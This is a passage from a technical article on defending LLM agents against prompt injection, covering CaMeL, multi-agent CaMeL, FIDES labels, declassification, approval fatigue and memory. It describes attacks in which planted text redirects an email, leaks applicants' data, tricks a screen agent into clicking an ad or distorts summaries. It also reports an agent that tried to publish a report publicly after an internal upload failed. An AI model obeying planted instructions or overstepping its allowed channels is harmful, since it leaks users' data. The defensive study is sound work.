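| Code then execute | The privileged model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search made from the request |

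A support chatbot built as an action selector could send a customer a link to their last order or to the password settings, but it couldn't explain why an import failed, because it never reads the data it retrieves.

Even restricted answers may carry injected instructions. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model turn outside documentation into a bare list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper, Willison (2025) wondered whether that limit is short enough, since a function's name can read like an instruction.

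A tool filter is a simpler relative of these patterns. A model chooses the tools a task needs before it reads any data, and software disables the rest. Researchers have tested the filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) and planted attacks. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 6.5%, with no measurable drop in completed tasks. In *NOMOS* (2026), which used only 16 of the tasks, 11.8% of attacks still succeeded and task completion fell by 20.8 percentage points. *NOMOS* also presents an alternative design that checks each tool call against a written policy, which stopped every attack but reduced task completion by 8.3 percentage points.

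The filter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs. An agent that answers bug reports must be able to comment, and an attacker could receive stolen code through a public comment.

### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the planted text.

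Their system, CaMeL, fixes the plan in advance and also tracks the data:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever the program needs a value from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and attaches the same record to anything computed from that value.
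4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

A policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts. In Bob's case, the interpreter would trace the address to the notes and, if it was unfamiliar, prompt the user before sending anything.

Because the program is fixed, planted text can't add a step. It can still influence which existing branch runs and what data goes into each step, so preventing theft also depends on the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues concede that users have to write and maintain these policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, was nervous about any design that relies on ordinary users to do this.

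A fixed program also can't handle a request such as "do the tasks on this list", because the steps are in text that the privileged model isn't allowed to read. And the model has to write code to process each tool's output without seeing an example, so developers must describe the exact format of every tool's results.

In later tests by researchers with competing designs, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but left many tasks unfinished. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 64% to 30%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while the researchers' own system completed 59. In one set of results in *Kairos* (2026), with CaMeL's policies on, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 40% of tasks. These figures may understate what CaMeL can do, because the researchers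 had little reason to tune it.

CaMeL also lowers task completion less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 112 professional tasks that a group of agents shared. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The team ran CaMeL without policies, and adding them could block more tasks.

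Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the plan has to anticipate whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The paper's version kept at most 57% of leading models' performance, and attackers could still exploit the plan's existing branches. For example, if the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, a fake notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click the ad. Policies that can restrict a specific action like "send email" can also do little to restrict "click", because a click can have many different effects.

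### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, and the coordinator included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. Every agent ran CaMeL, again without policies.

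The third agent treated the coordinator's whole request as its user's instructions, so text planted in the database reached the agent's privileged model. The model then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The instruction may not contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read the variables' contents. In tests on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models, on average 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL.

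None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so these designs had drawbacks but no security benefit for that model in the test. But the attacks were prepared in advance, and an attacker who adapts may do better. The argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES lets the model change its plan as it learns more, but what the model reads may restrict what it can do next.

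Every piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it. Anything made from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people on all of their lists may read it. This is Denning's method of combining classes, applied while the agent runs:

1. A tool returns a result with labels attached.
2. If the result's label is more restrictive than the label on the model's context, FIDES can store the result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name.
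3. The model can put a question about the variable to a quarantined model, or open the variable. Opening it changes the label on the context for the rest of the run.
4. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool and allows or blocks the call.

One basic rule allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient has permission to read it. The software computes the labels that these rules check, so an attacker who fools the model can't change them.

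Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce "explicit secrecy", meaning it never copies private data into a place where outsiders may look. The proof doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. To block those inferences too, FIDES would have to forbid nearly every public action after any private read, which the team considered too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that an attacker can make such leaks efficient.

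In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against FIDES. When FIDES ran without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, about as many as with a tool filter. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text in variables mainly helps the agent finish more tasks when the checks are on.

| Setting | Tasks completed without protection | With labels and checks only | With FIDES |
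|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Some of the loss is intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill, and FIDES blocks this because someone else may have written the file. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over labels and checks alone grew from 8 points to 16.

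Costa and colleagues didn't measure the extra time or computation, but each question to the quarantined model adds a step. In a later Microsoft test on simulated websites, a system built on FIDES took about as many steps as an unprotected agent. The tasks, such as posting a comment, never required the agent to open hidden text, so the test measured the overhead at its lowest.

### A triage run with labels

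In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates FIDES with an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The table applies the same rules to the example company. The comment tool accepts only data that anyone may read, and the tool that changes private code does not run once the agent has read untrusted text.

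| What has happened | Label on the agent's context | Can it comment in public? | Can it change private code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer starts the run | Trusted, anyone may read | Yes | Yes |
| The agent reads a stranger's report | Untrusted, anyone may read | Yes | No |
| The agent opens a private file | Untrusted, only the 40 engineers may read | No | No |

When the agent has read only the report, it can ask the stranger for more detail or point to public documentation. Once the agent opens the private file, the software blocks all its public comments for the rest of the run, even those unrelated to the file. The agent can then show a draft comment to an engineer, who decides whether to release it.

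The strictest form of the secrecy rule would have barred this agent from commenting publicly at all, because it can read the private repository. Labels that track what the agent reads during a run let it answer reports that don't require private code. But outsiders may learn something when a report goes unanswered, since the agent may have opened a private file while working on it.

The introduction to Microsoft's example describes a stricter rule that would block comments once the agent has read any untrusted text. The sample code doesn't apply that rule to the comment tool, and applying it there would make a triage agent useless.

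Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to existing products, according to its *Information-flow control*. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to what it returns, and GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for checking them. Checking labels would have blocked Invariant's 2025 demonstration, in which an agent copied private information into a public repository. It could also prevent accidents, such as a reply to one person's email that reveals sales figures from another person's email.

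Developers have to turn these features on, and Copilot CLI's checks don't yet cover every tool. Microsoft has published no results from their use, so the features are better evidence that labels can be built into real products than that the labels work well there.

### Releasing one yes or no

Suppose the company wants to tell strangers whether a bug they report is already on its private list. This releases private information, so it needs a declassification step:

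1. The company fixes the question in advance: is this bug already on the list?
2. A quarantined model reads the report and the list. Software restricts its output to "yes" or "no".
3. Ordinary software posts "duplicate: yes" or "duplicate: no" under the report.

The triage agent never opens the list, so it can keep commenting in public. FIDES supports releases like this by recording each value's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't measure its reliability.

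Each answer reveals at most one bit, but the stranger chooses what to report. Someone who reports a guessed security flaw and gets a "yes" learns that the company knows about it, perhaps before it has a fix. Narrower guesses can then show where the flaw is. Text planted in the report may also change the question, so that "yes" refers to a different bug on the list. The list should therefore contain no security flaws or other secrets, and the company should limit how many automatic answers a person can get.

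One of Microsoft's sample policies is stricter about who can cause a release. The agent may send private material to people not entitled to it if no untrusted text influenced the decision. Otherwise, the software asks the user first. The duplicate check breaks this rule because a stranger's report shapes the answer, so the company would have to knowingly accept an exception.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) left advance declassification out of the system they describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They argue that a person should approve each release because whether it is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Approving each release is safer for free text, but for a one-word answer about a list without secrets, it would probably take more of the engineers' time than the risk justifies.

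### Labels that keep growing

A label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads, so an agent that reads many sources in one run may be unable to write anywhere by the end. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion", where every label ends up covering everything and gives the software no useful information.

The simplest response is to start a new run for each task. The dual-model pattern also helps, because text in a variable doesn't affect the label on the main model's context until that model opens the variable. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) extends the pattern by letting a subordinate agent use tools and restricting them only after the agent reads untrusted data.

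Researchers have also tried to make labels less restrictive. One method identifies the few passages that influenced an answer, has the model rewrite the answer from those passages alone, and gives the new answer only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These estimates can be wrong, and an attacker can try to make them wrong, so this approach loses some of the certainty that makes labels useful.

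### Missing and wrong labels

The policy engine does not verify the labels it receives. In Agent Framework, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label the company's private document search disables both checks for its results. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. It should be, at least for agents that can publish, because an overly strict label causes a visible failure, while an overly loose one may cause a leak that nobody notices.

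Microsoft also suggests inferring cautious labels from the metadata MCP tools already provide. Results from a tool that reaches the open internet would count as untrusted, and results from a tool that requires a login would count as private.

Some carefully chosen labels are still wrong. GitHub's MCP server and GitHub's integrity filtering both treat everything in a private repository as trusted, whoever wrote it. FIDES treats an email's listed recipients as its readers, although one of them may have forwarded it to someone else. Developers could also have a classifier promote a document from untrusted to trusted, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the classifier.

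### Text that misleads without triggering an action

CaMeL and FIDES control what an agent does, but neither ensures that what the agent writes is true. If an engineer asks for a summary of a stranger's bug report, text planted in the report can make the agent describe a serious flaw as harmless. The engineer then closes the report, and neither design prevents this because the agent took no forbidden action.

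Such attacks don't appear in the headline results. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues excluded all three after inspecting them. Their reasons for excluding cases included scoring errors and attacks that only altered text. The exclusions are fair for testing whether FIDES enforces its policies, but a company that relies on its agent's summaries should expect some of them to be manipulated.

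An agent forbidden from passing on any text that outsiders influenced couldn't summarise bug reports. The map-reduce pattern works better when there are many documents, because each document can distort only the answer about itself. For a single report, the summary should link to the original, and an engineer should read the original before closing a report that might describe a security flaw.

### Approvals that people stop reading

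When software blocks an action, it often asks a person to approve it. In 2023, Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This gives his prediction some support, but the figure is weak evidence on its own because most requests are probably safe.

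Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions.

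Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In one case inside the company, it also stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, much as the agents in the PixelLeak case did with screenshots. The classifier is clearly a better reviewer than a tired person, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

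Labels can instead reduce the number of requests for approval, because the software needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this reduction is the fair way to measure designs like FIDES, since an unprotected agent doing serious work would have to ask before every action with consequences. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent, running on the model o3-mini, finished without asking anyone. An agent that always asked before such actions finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can take them into account when planning.

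PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse, or vouch for, a text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement covers the whole email, including any planted instruction the user missed. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch attacks when asked, but Anthropic's experiment gives good reason to doubt this.

People do seem to read some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They surely reject some plans as a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a rare request about something they understand. When the software blocks a comment, it should therefore show the engineer the exact text and who would be able to read it. Microsoft's sample policy comes close by listing the people who would gain access.

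### Notes carried into a later session

The labels in Agent Framework cover what the model has read in the current run, so the developer also has to save them with any notes that a later run will read. Otherwise, an unlabelled memory tool would return every note as trusted and public.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, treats changes to an agent's memory as privileged actions that untrusted data shouldn't influence without authorisation. A strict version of this rule would stop the triage agent from remembering anything about strangers' reports. The company could instead let the agent save such notes with an "untrusted" label and apply that label from the start to any run that reads them. Such a run could still comment in public but couldn't change private code.

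The company should store the notes for each audience separately and load only those the task needs, so that one restrictive note doesn't limit every later run. For a note about private code, it should also record the source repository rather than a fixed list of readers, so that anyone who loses access to the repository also loses access to the note.

The same problem can arise during a long run, when software replaces the agent's history with a summary. A summary of private code is still private, and a summary of text with a planted instruction can still contain that instruction. Microsoft is considering whether to weaken labels at this point, so that one untrusted report doesn't restrict everything that follows, but keeping the old label until a person has reviewed the summary is safer.
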